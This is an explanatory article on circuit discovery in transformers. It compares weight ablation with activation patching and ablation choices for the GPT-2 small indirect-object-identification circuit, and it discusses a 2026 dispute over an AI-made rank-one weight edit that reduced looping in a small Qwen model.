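# Weight ablation and circuit discovery in transformers, compared with activation-based methods

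## The parts of a transformer and the idea of a circuit

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain what a trained neural network does in terms of its parts. Most of this work now concerns transformers, the kind of network behind nearly all large language models. To find out which parts of a transformer produce some behaviour, researchers usually interfere with the model and watch the output. They can either set some of its weights to zero, which changes the model for every text it processes, or leave the weights alone and overwrite some of the numbers that pass through the model while it processes one particular text. Researchers use both methods to look for a circuit, a (hopefully small) set of parts that accounts for the behaviour.

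These experiments are simple to run, but their results are easy to misread, often because the researcher loses track of exactly what the intervention removed. It helps to choose one example and understand the parts of a transformer first.

### The running example

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studies how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the next word should be "Mary". The paper calls this task indirect object identification (IOI), because Mary, who receives the drink, is the indirect object, while John is the subject. OpenAI released GPT-2 small in 2019, and researchers still use it because it is small enough to study part by part. The task is appealing partly because a person can write down a procedure that solves it: list the names so far, cross out any name that occurs twice,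 and give the one that remains.

Wang and colleagues generated their prompts from 15 sentence templates, filled with random first names, places and objects. Each template puts the two names in both orders, so the prompts also include "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". If the answer were always the second name, a model could get every prompt right by repeating that name. They also made a set of prompts with three different names. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) gives the example "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi bought flowers for". These prompts have the same grammar, but no name repeats, so there is no single right answer. This makes them a useful source of neutral values to replace the real ones.

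Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 small scored the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time across 100,000 prompts, and gave the right name an average probability of 49%. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports 79.7% accuracy for the same model. The gap probably comes from a stricter scoring rule that requires the right name to be the model's top guess, since the model can score "Mary" above "John" when its top guess is "the".

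### From tokens to logits

A language model processes text as tokens, which are usually words or pieces of words. The example has 14 tokens, including the comma. GPT-2 small turns each token into a vector of 768 numbers, called the token's embedding, and adds a second vector that encodes the token's position. The sum is the starting value of the residual stream, the vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to.

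The model has 12 layers, and each contains an attention layer of 12 heads followed by an MLP layer (a small two-step network, short for multilayer perceptron). If x is the stream when it enters a layer, then

x′ = x + h₁(x) + h₂(x) + … + h₁₂(x)

x″ = x′ + MLP(x′)

and x″ goes on to the next layer. The plus signs matter more than anything else here. As Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, point out, the stream at any depth is simply the sum of the original embedding and everything that earlier layers have added. No layer erases anything, though a later one can cancel an earlier contribution by adding its negative.

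Attention heads are the only parts that move information between positions. The prediction happens at the last token, "to", and the name "Mary" sits ten tokens earlier, so some head has to bring it across. Each head has four weight matrices for this:

- The query matrix is applied at the current position and the key matrix at that position and every earlier one. The dot products of the resulting vectors, after normalisation, are a set of proportions that sum to one: how much the head attends to each token.
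- The value matrix turns the stream at each of those positions into a shorter vector, 64 numbers long in GPT-2 small. The head averages these vectors in the proportions just computed, and the output matrix converts the average back to 768 numbers, which the head adds to the stream.

Elhage and colleagues stress that these two jobs are separable. The query and key matrices determine where the information comes from, and the value and output matrices determine what the head copies. A head can therefore fail by reading from the wrong place or by copying the wrong thing, and disabling the whole head doesn't show which failure occurred.

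An MLP layer works on each position separately. It multiplies the stream by one matrix to get 3,072 numbers, passes each through a nonlinear function that pushes most negative values towards zero, and multiplies the results by a second matrix to get back to 768 numbers. Each of the 3,072 intermediate numbers is a neuron. Its incoming weights determine when it activates, and its outgoing weights determine what it adds to the stream.

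After the last layer, the model rescales the stream and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, which produces a raw score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns these logits into probabilities.

The weights are the entries of all these matrices, about 124 million of them. Training fixes them, and they are the same for every prompt. Activations are the values the model computes from a particular prompt, including the stream vectors, attention proportions, neuron values and logits. Setting a head's output matrix to zero removes that head's contribution at all 14 positions of the example and in every other text. Overwriting the head's output at the word "to" in this prompt changes its output only at that position, and only for this prompt.

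### Putting a number on "Mary"

We need a score to tell whether an intervention damaged the answer. The usual choice for IOI is the logit difference, which is the logit for the right answer minus the logit for a chosen wrong one. The numbers in this table are invented, and the vocabulary is limited to three words to keep the arithmetic short.

| | Mary | John | the | Logit difference | KL divergence from the full model |
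|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 15.0 | 12.0 | 14.0 | 3.0 | 0 |
| Without head A | 13.8 | 12.6 | 14.0 | 1.2 | 0.20 |
| Without head B | 13.0 | 10.0 | 14.0 | 3.0 | 0.46 |

In the full model the logit difference is 15.0 − 12.0 = 3.0. Because softmax is exponential, "Mary" is e³, or about 20, times as probable as "John". Without head A the difference drops to 1.2 and the ratio to about 3.3, so head A was worth 1.8 of the original 3.0. (The real average for GPT-2 small, in Wang and colleagues' measurements, is 3.56.)

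Removing head B lowers the logits of both names by the same amount, so the logit difference doesn't change, but "the" becomes the most probable next word. Head B presumably affected whether a name comes next, but not which name. The change does show up in the last column, which gives the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. It is the sum over all tokens of p × log(p/q), where p is the token's probability in the full model and q is its probability in the altered one. It is zero only when the two distributions are identical.

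Which score is better depends on the question. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) trust the logit difference most, partly because heads like B don't affect it when the question is about choosing between two names. It is also close to a linear function of the residual stream, they argue, so each component's contribution adds to the total. Probabilities are less linear, and adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by one percentage point or by forty, depending on where it started. KL divergence suits someone who wants to preserve everything the model does on a prompt, but it also tracks changes unrelated to the task.

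### Nodes, edges and single weights

Since the residual stream is a sum, the input to any component is the embedding plus the outputs of all the components before it. A transformer can therefore be drawn as a graph in which each component is a node, with an edge to every later node that receives its output. Edges can skip layers. For example, a head in the first layer connects directly to a head in the tenth, because the first head's output is still a term in the sum.

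GPT-2 small has 144 heads and 12 MLP layers, but its graph has about 32,000 edges, the figure used in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023). There are so many because each head has three inputs (for its query, key and value), and each input receives the embedding and the output of every component in earlier layers. For a head in the last layer, that is the embedding plus 143 components, which makes 3 × 144 = 432 edges into a single head.

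A signal from one head to another passes through the first head's output matrix and then through, say, the second head's query matrix, so the edge between them is not itself one of the model's weights. Multiplying the two matrices gives what Elhage and colleagues call virtual weights, which describe the direct effect of one unit on another through the residual stream. Virtual weights aren't stored in the model's files, but anyone can compute them from the weights that are, without running a prompt.

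The effect of a removal depends on the unit removed. Disabling a node alters the input of every component downstream. Disabling an edge alters the input of only one receiver and leaves the node's other connections intact, which is why Miller and colleagues describe it as the more specific intervention. Weights are a finer unit in one sense, since a single head has nearly 200,000 of them, but they are not subdivisions of edges, because a weight in a head's output matrix contributes to every edge that leaves the head. An analysis in edges and an analysis in weights can therefore both be correct about the same behaviour without their parts matching one to one.

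### Circuits, ablation and patching

A circuit is a subset of a model's components, connections or weights that researchers propose as the source of a given behaviour. For IOI, Wang and colleagues proposed a circuit of 26 attention heads. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) use "circuit" for any sparse subgraph that recovers a substantial fraction of the model's performance, and accept that the result varies with how one draws the graph and selects the edges.

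Ablation means disabling part of a model to see how its output changes. Weights are simple to ablate because researchers can set them to zero. An activation has to be replaced with some value, which can be zero (zero ablation), its average over a dataset (mean ablation), or its value on another input (resample ablation). Researchers disagree about which to use. They also use ablation to test a whole circuit, by ablating everything outside it and checking whether the model still predicts "Mary".

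Activation patching means running a model on one input while inserting activations saved from another. In the example, one would run the original prompt, then run "When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave a drink to", where the right answer is "John", and save the activations from both runs. A third run repeats the original prompt but replaces one head's output with its value from the second run. If the logit difference falls sharply, that head's output carries information that depends on which name repeats, since the two prompts differ only in that respect.

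### When a component does several jobs

Many neurons respond to several unrelated concepts, which makes circuits harder to analyze. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions by representing them as overlapping directions. A feature here is a property of the input, such as being in French. A space of 768 dimensions has room for only 768 mutually perpendicular directions, so further features have to overlap, and a readout of one then picks up a little of the others. This interference is tolerable as long as few features are present at once.

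*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) demonstrated superposition in very small networks and acknowledged that nobody knew how far the result carried over to real ones. Neurons with several meanings are weaker evidence for superposition than they seem, because perpendicular feature directions also produce such neurons when they don't line up with the neuron axes, as Shi, Li and colleagues note in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026). In either case, removing one neuron or one weight may slightly damage several unrelated abilities without cleanly disabling any of them.

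One way around the problem is a transcoder, a separately trained sparse network that imitates an MLP layer with more readable units, which researchers also call features. In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) train transcoders with two penalties, one for departing from the real layer's output and one for total feature activity, so that few features are active on any one token. They found a feature in GPT-2 small and, using the weights alone, saw that its strongest direct inputs were tokens like "owsky" and "kowski", the ends of Polish surnames.

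The resulting circuit may describe the substitute rather than the original model. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) replaced all the MLP layers of an 18-layer model with a variant of this design. On a test set that excluded the easiest prompts, the substitute's top prediction matched the original's only half the time. They therefore added correction terms for each prompt to make the outputs agree exactly, but they state that even exact agreement does not guarantee the same mechanism.

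### Matching the output and matching the mechanism

Behavioural faithfulness is how closely the output matches the full model's when everything outside the circuit is ablated. For IOI, the common measure is the share of the full model's logit difference that remains. If the logit difference is 3.0 for the full model and 2.4 for the circuit alone, the circuit scores 80%.

A circuit is mechanistically faithful if it computes the output in the same way as the full model. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) compares the problem to sorting algorithms, many of which produce the same sorted list by different steps. For a cruder example using the IOI prompts, suppose a circuit only copies the second name in the sentence. It answers "Mary" on the John-and-Mary prompt and could score 100%, but it fails when the names are in the other order.

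More varied prompts would expose that false match, and *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) similarly argues that agreement on a single prompt is very weak evidence that a circuit and a model share an algorithm. Even with varied prompts, a circuit may score well because it happens to be compatible with the replacement values that the experimenter inserted around it, as *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) points out. Ameisen and colleagues test for mechanism more directly by perturbing the original model and the substitute in the same way and comparing their responses.

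Behavioural faithfulness is easier to measure than mechanistic faithfulness, but people usually want to claim the latter. For the sentence about the drink, the practical question is which of GPT-2 small's 144 heads, 12 MLP layers, 32,000 edges or 124 million weights produce the answer "Mary", and how to verify that they do.

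## Removing weights compared with replacing activations

Setting a weight to zero changes every activation that depends on it, and replacing activations is sometimes equivalent to making a fixed change to the weights. Two experiments can therefore be equivalent even if they have different names. Experiments that sound similar can also lead to different conclusions about whether a component matters. Simple algebra can show whether two experiments are equivalent.

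### A unit with two inputs

Suppose a unit computes y = 2·x₁ − x₂, and x₁ averages 0.5 over the dataset. To find out what x₁ contributes, a researcher can delete the weight 2, which leaves y = −x₂, or keep the weight and replace x₁ with its average, which gives y = 2·0.5 − x₂ = 1 − x₂.

| Input | y in the intact unit | y without the weight 2 | y with x₁ mean-ablated |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ = 3, x₂ = 1 | 5 | −1 | 0 |
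| x₁ = 0, x₂ = 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |

The two methods roughly agree on the first input, where deleting the weight lowers y by 6 and mean ablation lowers it by 5. On the second input, deleting the weight changes nothing because x₁ is 0, but mean ablation raises y from −1 to 0. x₁ is usually higher than 0, and mean ablation removes the information that it is low here.

The difference is easier to see after splitting the contribution of x₁ into two terms:

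2·x₁ = 2·0.5 + 2·(x₁ − 0.5)

Deleting the weight removes both the first term, which is the same for every input, and the second, which varies. Mean ablation removes only the second. If x₁ were always 3, deleting its weight would lower y by 6 on every input, and mean ablation would leave y unchanged. Whether that constant 6 should count as part of the behaviour depends on the research question, and researchers decide this when they choose a replacement value.

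### The same algebra for an attention head

An attention head works the same way, with vectors in place of single numbers. Let z be the 64-number average of value vectors that a head computes at some position, and let W be the head's output matrix. The head adds W·z to the residual stream. If W is all zeros, the head adds zero whatever z is, so zeroing the output matrix has exactly the same effect as zero-ablating the head at every position of every prompt. Comparing the logits from the two methods is a useful check on code, because they should match up to rounding error. If they don't, one likely cause is that the code changed the bias, a constant vector that GPT-2 small adds once per attention layer after summing the heads. Neither intervention should change it.

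Removing an attention head by zeroing weights requires zeroing its output matrix. Zeroing the query matrix and its bias makes every attention score zero, so the head attends equally to all unmasked tokens and still writes their average. Zeroing the value matrix but keeping its bias makes the head write the same vector at every position.

Yu, Niu and colleagues (2024), in *Functional Faithfulness in the Wild*, describe pruning a component as patching it with zeros. They consider this the strictest form of removal because other replacement values often retain traces of the original input. The equivalence applies only to whole components, since zeroing a single weight inside a head leaves the rest of the head running.

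Mean ablation replaces W·z with a fixed vector m, the head's average output. If the researcher uses a single average for all positions, setting W to zero and adding m to the layer's bias has the same effect, just as the mean-ablated toy unit became 1 − x₂. When all the prompts share a template, researchers often use a separate average for each position. The matching weight edit would then need a separate bias for each position, which ordinary transformer layers don't have.

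No weight edit can reproduce resample ablation. Suppose the toy unit receives x₁ = 0, x₂ = 1, and the researcher replaces x₁ with its value from another input. The result is y = 5 if that value is 3, and y = −3 if it is −1. A model with fixed weights gives one output for each input, so no single edit can produce both. Weight edits cannot reproduce activation patching for the same reason, since the values it inserts come from a second prompt. Averaging y over many borrowed values gives the mean-ablation result in this linear example, but not in a transformer, where later layers are nonlinear.

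### One receiver, one position, one prompt

If a second unit computes v = 4·x₁, then on the input x₁ = 3, x₂ = 1, deleting the weight 2 lowers y to −1 and leaves v at 12. Zero-ablating x₁ instead lowers y to −1 and v to 0. Ablating a unit removes its effect on every unit that reads it, whereas deleting a single weight removes its effect on only one of them.

A neuron in GPT-2 small has 768 outgoing weights, one for each number in the residual stream. Zeroing all of them has the same effect as zero-ablating the neuron, whereas zeroing its incoming weights holds the neuron at a constant value determined by its bias.

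Connections between distant components are harder to cut by editing weights. Suppose a researcher wants to stop head A from influencing the query of one later head while leaving A's other connections alone. The later head's query matrix multiplies the whole residual stream and gets no separate input from A. An edit could make that matrix ignore the 64 directions in which A writes, but it would then also ignore anything other components write in those directions. With activations, the researcher can simply subtract A's output from the stream before computing that one query.

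Weight ablation also cannot target a position or a prompt, since an edited matrix is in force at every token of every text. Its effect can still vary from token to token, however. If an edit adds a matrix ΔW to W, the layer's output becomes

(W + ΔW)·z = W·z + ΔW·z

The second term depends on z, the layer's input at that token. *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (2026) uses this identity to distinguish weight updates from steering vectors, which are constant vectors added to a model's activations to change its behaviour. A weight edit also adds a vector, but the vector generally differs from token to token and is zero where the relevant part of z is zero.

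Some activation interventions translate back into weights. To remove a direction d (a vector of length one) from a layer's output h = W·z, subtract the part of h that lies along d. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) gives the algebra, where dᵀh is the dot product of d and h:

h − d(dᵀh) = (W − ddᵀW)·z

So projecting out a direction at every token is the same as one fixed edit to W. Adding a constant vector requires a bias, because no change to W alone produces the same vector for every possible z. More generally, as *WAQS* (2026) points out, any intervention that multiplies the activation by a fixed matrix and adds a fixed vector folds exactly into the weights and biases, even though its effect varies with the input.

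### The Qwen edit

This algebra was central to a dispute in November 2026. On November 2, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026) reported in *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had improved a much smaller model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, by editing 0.016% of its weights without gradient training. Accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose from 7.9% to 48.1%. They called this "natively" editing the weights and predicted that language models would soon optimise networks this way.

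The small model's main trouble was looping. It repeated the same lines of reasoning until it ran out of tokens, which happened on 93% of the problems before the edit and 33% after it. Barry (2026), in *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?*, reconstructed the fix from Astra's logs:

1. Astra wrote four pairs of short texts, each pair containing a productive piece of reasoning and a looping version of it. It ran all eight through the model and subtracted the average residual stream on the productive texts from the average on the looping ones. Scaled to length one, the difference is a "loop direction", u.
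2. An MLP layer's output is a weighted sum of the columns of its second matrix, with one column per neuron and the neuron's activation as the weight. Column wⱼ points along u by the amount uᵀwⱼ.
3. Astra replaced each chosen column wⱼ with wⱼ − α(uᵀwⱼ)u. At α = 1 this removes the part of the column that lies along u. At α = 6, the value in the final edit, a column that used to write +a along u writes −5a.

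The final edit covers 64 columns in each of two layers, and each column has 1,024 entries, which makes 131,072 weights. But every column changes by some multiple of u, so within a layer the whole edit is just u and a list of multiples, v. As a matrix it is ΔW = uvᵀ, a rank-one matrix, the simplest kind there is. Putting it into the identity above gives

ΔW·h = u(vᵀh) = (v·h)u

where h is now the vector of neuron activations at one token. The edit adds u to the residual stream, in an amount that depends linearly on how active the edited neurons are. Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *A closer look at "Sparks of Weight-Space Programming"*, reached the same result and concluded that the edit is a special case of context-dependent activation steering. *Scalpel and Brush* (2026) describes edits to these columns as a steering vector that the neuron's activation switches on.

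The edit acts more strongly on looping text, but it also acts on text that finishes, so "switches on" slightly overstates the difference. *A Bias in Disguise* (Syed, 2026) reports that the average amount the 64 neurons in the earlier layer write along u is 0.098 on looping text and 0.063 on text that finishes. With α = 6, the average push away from u is about 0.59 on looping text and 0.38 on text that would have finished without the edit.

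The edit also starts as an ablation but mostly goes beyond one. Setting α = 1 on every column of both layers, which is the projection from the earlier algebra section, raised accuracy on practice problems from about 9% to 33%. Setting α = 3 raised it to 48%, and the final 64-column version reached 55%. A random direction gave 12.5%. Removing what these layers wrote along u therefore helped a lot, but much of the gain came from writing the opposite. The α = 1 result is evidence about what the original layers were doing, while the higher scores are better evidence about what the model can do when the edit reverses their output along u.

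Nobody in the exchange disputed that the edit stops most of the loops, but there was an objection to the word "natively". Honnibal (2026) pointed out in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post is misleading* that Astra read raw weights only in experiments on much smaller networks, with 17,000 to 172,000 weights. For Qwen, it wrote Python programs and could run the model on up to 50 batches of problems or texts. Wang, Hsu and colleagues likewise compare Astra to a clever researcher using known steering techniques with well-chosen synthetic data.

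Barry's own experiment supports them. He noticed that choosing v is a linear program, a standard optimisation problem with linear constraints. The constraints all concern activations, requiring v·h to be strongly negative on looping tokens and close to zero on productive ones, while the sum of the absolute values in v is kept small. Solving this program with Astra's direction gave an edit of 16,291 weights that scored 51.7% on MATH-500, compared with 50.9% for Astra's edit in the same test. When Barry also replaced Astra's direction with one computed from the model's real outputs, the score was 47.8%, so most of the improvement didn't require a language model.

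### Weight edits that add a constant

Syed tackled the same looping problem with ordinary gradient descent, but trained only the weights with the largest gradients on the model's own correct answers. Changing 1,398 weights raised MATH-500 accuracy from 15.4% to about 43%, with a limit of 4,096 tokens.

Of those 1,398 weights, 888 were in just four columns of the output matrices in the first three layers. The activations that multiply these columns hardly vary. One averages −2.688 with a standard deviation of 0.067, so changing its column by Δ adds roughly −2.688·Δ at every token. The change acts as a bias, like the constant 6 that x₁ would contribute if it were always 3. Qwen's linear layers have no bias terms, and Syed suggests that gradient descent found the easiest available substitute.

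Syed tested this on an edit trained only in those four columns. With three fixed vectors added, one per layer, the unedited model solved 45.8% of the first 96 problems, compared with 42.7% for the edited model and 11.5% for the original. Adding the vectors also reduced the unedited model's average KL divergence from the edited model from 0.108 to 0.010. However, the edited model finished its reasoning on 69 of the problems, and the model with added vectors on only 57. He did not test whether the other 510 weights in the full 1,398-weight edit also act as a constant, and those weights work better alone than the 888 do.

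A constant vector can't be absorbed exactly into a weight matrix for every possible input, but a nearly constant activation makes a good approximation possible. Some methods also count as both weight changes and activation changes. *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (2025) trains one steering vector per layer, keeps all other weights fixed, and matches the performance of a model fully tuned with reinforcement learning. The vectors are added to activations, but they are also trained parameters that make up 0.0016% of the model's total.

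Astra's edit and Syed's seem to act differently. In Syed's tests, with a limit of 32,768 tokens, Astra's edit scored 52.1% and a half-strength version of Syed's largest edit scored 46.7%. Together they scored 62.2%, which would be surprising if both did the same thing.

### What "weight-based" tells the reader of a result

The term "weight-based" describes where a change is stored, but not what it adds to the activations or whether anyone ran the model to find it. Astra's edit is stored in weights, but its direction came from activations on eight texts, and Astra picked the 64 columns per layer by how much they wrote along u on looping text. The virtual weights from the previous section are weight-based in a stricter sense, because a researcher can compute them without running a prompt. Zeroing a head's output matrix and measuring the logit difference on IOI prompts falls in between. This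 gives the same numbers as zero-ablating the head, and they depend just as much on the choice of prompts.

Even so, a change in weights is not always equivalent to a simple change in activations. *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic* fine-tunes one copy of a model on examples of a trait and another on examples of its opposite, then steers with the difference between their weights. It finds that this often generalises further than activation steering. Astra's edit was easy to translate into activations because it changed only two layers and used one direction in each. A change spread over many layers adds different vectors at different tokens, and each layer also receives the altered output of earlier layers. *Recoverable but Not Stationary* (2026) approximates such a change by averaging its effect on one layer's activations over many examples. Adding that average to the original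 model reproduced the effect closely in one test and only partly in another.

One of Syed's controls produced the most awkward finding for circuit discovery. Training 1,398 randomly chosen weights barely helped, scoring 16.3%, so the choice of weights mattered at that size. Training 139,750 randomly chosen weights, about as many as Astra changed, scored 43.4%, level with the gradient-chosen edits. If training enough randomly chosen weights can fix a behaviour, a successful edit of that size is weak evidence that the edited weights caused the problem.

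## Choosing the prompts, the score and the replacement value

Two researchers can ablate everything outside the same circuit in the same model and get very different scores, because ablation can be done in many ways. Miller and colleagues list six choices that researchers have to make in an ablation experiment. They compared seven published circuit studies and found that no two used the same combination. The table gives the main options and what Wang and colleagues chose when they tested their IOI circuit.

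| Choice | Options | Test of the IOI circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Granularity | Layers, heads and MLP layers, neurons, learned features | Attention heads |
| Component type | Nodes, edges, or whole paths from input to output | Nodes |
| Replacement value | Zero, mean, resample, noise | Mean over three-name prompts |
| Token positions | All, or specific ones | The ones the circuit specifies |
| Direction | Disrupt a normal run, or restore a disrupted one | Disrupt a normal run |
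| Set | The circuit, or everything outside it | Everything outside it |

The researcher also has to choose the prompts and the score.

### What the contrast prompts hold fixed

Mean and resample ablation take their replacement values from other prompts, so they preserve whatever those prompts share with the originals. For the sentence about John and Mary, values from a prompt with three different names still reflect an English sentence in which somebody is about to receive something, but not the original names or the fact that one of them repeats. Changing only the second "John" to "Mary" removes less, because the replacement values still contain both names.

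The task being studied therefore depends heavily on the contrast prompts. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for comparing circuit-finding methods, gives an IOI example. If the contrast swaps a name for a random one, the task becomes choosing the right name over a random name, which is different from producing the indirect object. The benchmark fixes one set of contrasts for everyone.

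Heimersheim and Nanda use the prompt "The Colosseum is in" to show that the choice of contrasting prompt can change which parts of the model an experiment finds. Replacement values from "The Louvre is in" locate the parts that handle the landmark, while values from an Italian translation locate the parts that track the language. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest narrow contrasts for exploring what each component tracks, and broad ones for confirming a circuit. The broad contrasts should vary everything the hypothesis mentions, which for IOI would include the order of the names.

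Good contrasting prompts are not always available, because the two prompts usually have to match token by token except at a few positions. Li and Janson (2024) note in *Optimal ablation for interpretability* that suitable pairs may be difficult or impossible to find for more general behaviours. Zero ablation is appealing partly because it needs no second prompt.

### Units, positions and direction

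Miller and colleagues advise testing a circuit in the units that define it. If a circuit is a list of edges, keeping its nodes whole also keeps connections that aren't on the list. Bayat Makou and colleagues measured the effect on a task where Pythia models copy a token from earlier in a random sequence. Keeping every outgoing edge of each selected node gave accuracy up to 85 percentage points higher than keeping only the selected edges. Whole paths are more specific than edges, but their number grows exponentially with the number of layers, so few researchers have the compute to test them.

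The same advice applies to token positions. If the hypothesis is that a head matters only at the word "to", the test should ablate that head at the other 13 positions. Miller and colleagues did this for a published circuit that completes Python docstrings, and the circuit's score dropped sharply. The model was probably doing relevant computation at positions the circuit left out.

Direction and set combine to give four tests:

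- Ablate the circuit on a normal prompt. The answer should disappear.
- Ablate everything else on a normal prompt. The answer should survive.
- Run a contrast prompt and restore the circuit's normal activations. The answer should return.
- Run a contrast prompt and restore everything else. The answer should stay absent.

Researchers use both the second and the third to measure faithfulness, but the third is more lenient because the restored activations feed into every later component, so the signal can reach the output through connections outside the circuit. Ablating every edge outside the circuit on a normal prompt prevents this.

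### Where the score starts from

Wang and colleagues divide the circuit's logit difference by the full model's. This treats a logit difference of 0 as complete failure, which makes sense if the replacement values favour neither name. But if the values come from prompts where "John" is the right answer, ablating every component might turn a logit difference of 3.0 into −3.0. A circuit that reaches 1.5 would then score 50% by simple division, but 75% if measured by how much of the 6.0-logit gap between the fully ablated model and the intact one it recovers (4.5 logits).

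Mueller and colleagues use the second calculation:

faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(empty)) / (m(full model) − m(empty))

Here m is the logit difference and "empty" means that every component is ablated. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) uses the same baseline with mean ablation. It also measures completeness by ablating the circuit itself and scoring the result against that baseline. A perfect circuit then has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0.

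The replacement value can bias the baseline. Miller and colleagues tested a circuit in Pythia 2.8B for recalling which of three sports an athlete plays. Mean-ablating the whole model gave roughly 33% accuracy, the rate for random guessing. Resample ablation gave 0%, because every contrast prompt named a player of a different sport and the inserted values pushed the model towards that sport. The circuit also scored 0% under resample ablation.

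Yu and colleagues would replace logit differences with task accuracy, partly because a few outliers can dominate an average of raw logits. But as Heimersheim and Nanda point out, accuracy doesn't change until an effect crosses a threshold. If an answer counts as correct whenever "Mary" has a higher logit than "John", an ablation that cuts the logit difference from 3.0 to 0.1 leaves accuracy unchanged. Both scores come from the same run of the model, so there is little reason to report only one.

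### How far the IOI score moves

Wang and colleagues reported that their circuit recovers 87% of the full model's logit difference. Miller and colleagues repeated the test with other reasonable settings, and the score moved a long way:

- Ablating edges instead of nodes raised it substantially. With the token positions that the circuit specifies, the median was well over 100%.
- Resample ablation gave lower scores than mean ablation, although the difference was statistically significant only for nodes.
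- Ablating at every token position, instead of only the specified ones, lowered the score again.
- Computing the means from more three-name prompts raised it steadily. Wang and colleagues had used about seven prompts per template.
- Prompts that name the recipient second, like the running example, scored higher than prompts that name her first.

Some settings produced scores below 0%, meaning that the isolated circuit favoured the wrong name. The scores above 100% are arguably harder to reconcile with the original claim, because Wang and colleagues proposed a circuit of edges at specific positions.

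A score above 100% means that the ablation removed something that had been suppressing the correct answer. GPT-2 small has heads that consistently lower the logit difference on this task, and Heimersheim and Nanda call them an unsolved problem for judging circuits. A circuit with half of the helpful components and none of the harmful ones could still appear to recover everything. KL divergence would penalise the overshoot.

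Even the order of the arithmetic matters. Suppose there are two prompts:

| | Full model | Circuit | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 5.0 | 4.0 | 80% |
| Prompt 2 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 200% |
| Average | 2.75 | 2.5 | 91% or 140% |

Averaging the logit differences before dividing gives 2.5/2.75, or 91%, while averaging the per-prompt percentages gives 140%. Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences first. Miller and colleagues found that averaging the percentages gave substantially higher scores on the real data.

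Scores on individual prompts varied enormously, with a few in the tens of thousands of percent. The full model probably has almost no preference between the two names on those prompts, which puts the percentage's denominator near zero. Even the middle half of the scores spanned up to 50 percentage points. An average of 87% can therefore come from a circuit that overshoots on some prompts and fails on others, and readers need the distribution to see whether it does.

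The 87% figure depends on the test as well as the heads, and using a different test during the search might have led to a different circuit. The 26 heads may still do roughly what Wang and colleagues say they do.

### A model whose circuit is known

Nobody knows the correct IOI circuit in GPT-2 small, so it is hard to tell whether a bad score comes from a flaw in the circuit or in the test. Compiled models avoid this problem. A tool called Tracr turns a short program into the weights of a tiny transformer, so researchers know exactly how the model works without reverse-engineering it.

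One such model, X-Proportion, outputs at each position the proportion of characters so far that are "x". For the sequence y, x, z, x, w the right outputs are 0, 1/2, 1/3, 2/4 and 2/5. The computation has two steps:

1. The MLP in the first layer marks which characters are "x".
2. The attention head in the second layer averages those marks over the positions up to the current one.

For the second step, the head needs each character's position, which it gets through a direct edge from the input. The edge also transmits the characters themselves, but the program uses only the positions.

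The contrast sequence z, w, w, y, x changes the characters but not the positional information. If resample ablation uses this sequence on that edge, the head receives the same positional information as before, so the output doesn't change and the edge is left out of the circuit. Zero ablation includes the edge in the circuit because it erases the positional information, which the head needs to pick out the earlier characters, and the output breaks.

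Mean ablation preserves positional information if it uses a separate average for each position, but destroys it if it uses a single average pooled over all positions, because every position then receives the same vector. Even for a model this small, a description of a mean ablation experiment is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which average was used.

The difference had already distorted a benchmark. Conmy and colleagues tested three search algorithms on two compiled models. The algorithms used or approximated resample ablation, but were graded against the edges that matter under zero ablation, and none fully recovered those edges. Miller and colleagues graded them against the edges that matter under resample ablation, and adapted the two algorithms that had not worked on edges to do so. All three then recovered both circuits perfectly.

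Perfect recovery of a circuit in a tiny compiled model is weak evidence that the same discovery algorithms work on GPT-2 small, which was trained rather than compiled from a known program. The lesson about grading still applies to GPT-2 small, because the published circuits that researchers use as ground truth were also found with particular ablation methods.

### Zero and its critics

In IOI, whatever makes the model predict a name at all corresponds to the positional edge. Head B in the earlier invented example raised "Mary" and "John" equally. Three-name prompts should also be completed with a name, so replacement values taken from them preserve most of what head B adds, while zeros remove it. Miller and colleagues therefore recommend zero ablation for researchers who want the circuit to include what makes the model output a name, and mean ablation for those who take that as given. The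 advice on mean ablation assumes a mean over IOI-like prompts, since a mean over general text would also remove much of head B's contribution.

Yu and colleagues consider zeroing the strictest test of a circuit, and they reject the common objection that it pushes the model too far from its normal activations. Wang and colleagues had found that zeroing gave noisy results, which Yu and colleagues attribute to a weak circuit failing a harder test. In a later version of the work, *Sheaf Discovery with Joint Computation Graph Pruning and Flexible Granularity* (2025), Yu, Niu and colleagues argue that circuits are rarely worth discovering if they can't operate by themselves. Their method, which learns what to keep by gradient descent, finds parts of GPT-2 small that solve IOI with everything else set to zero.

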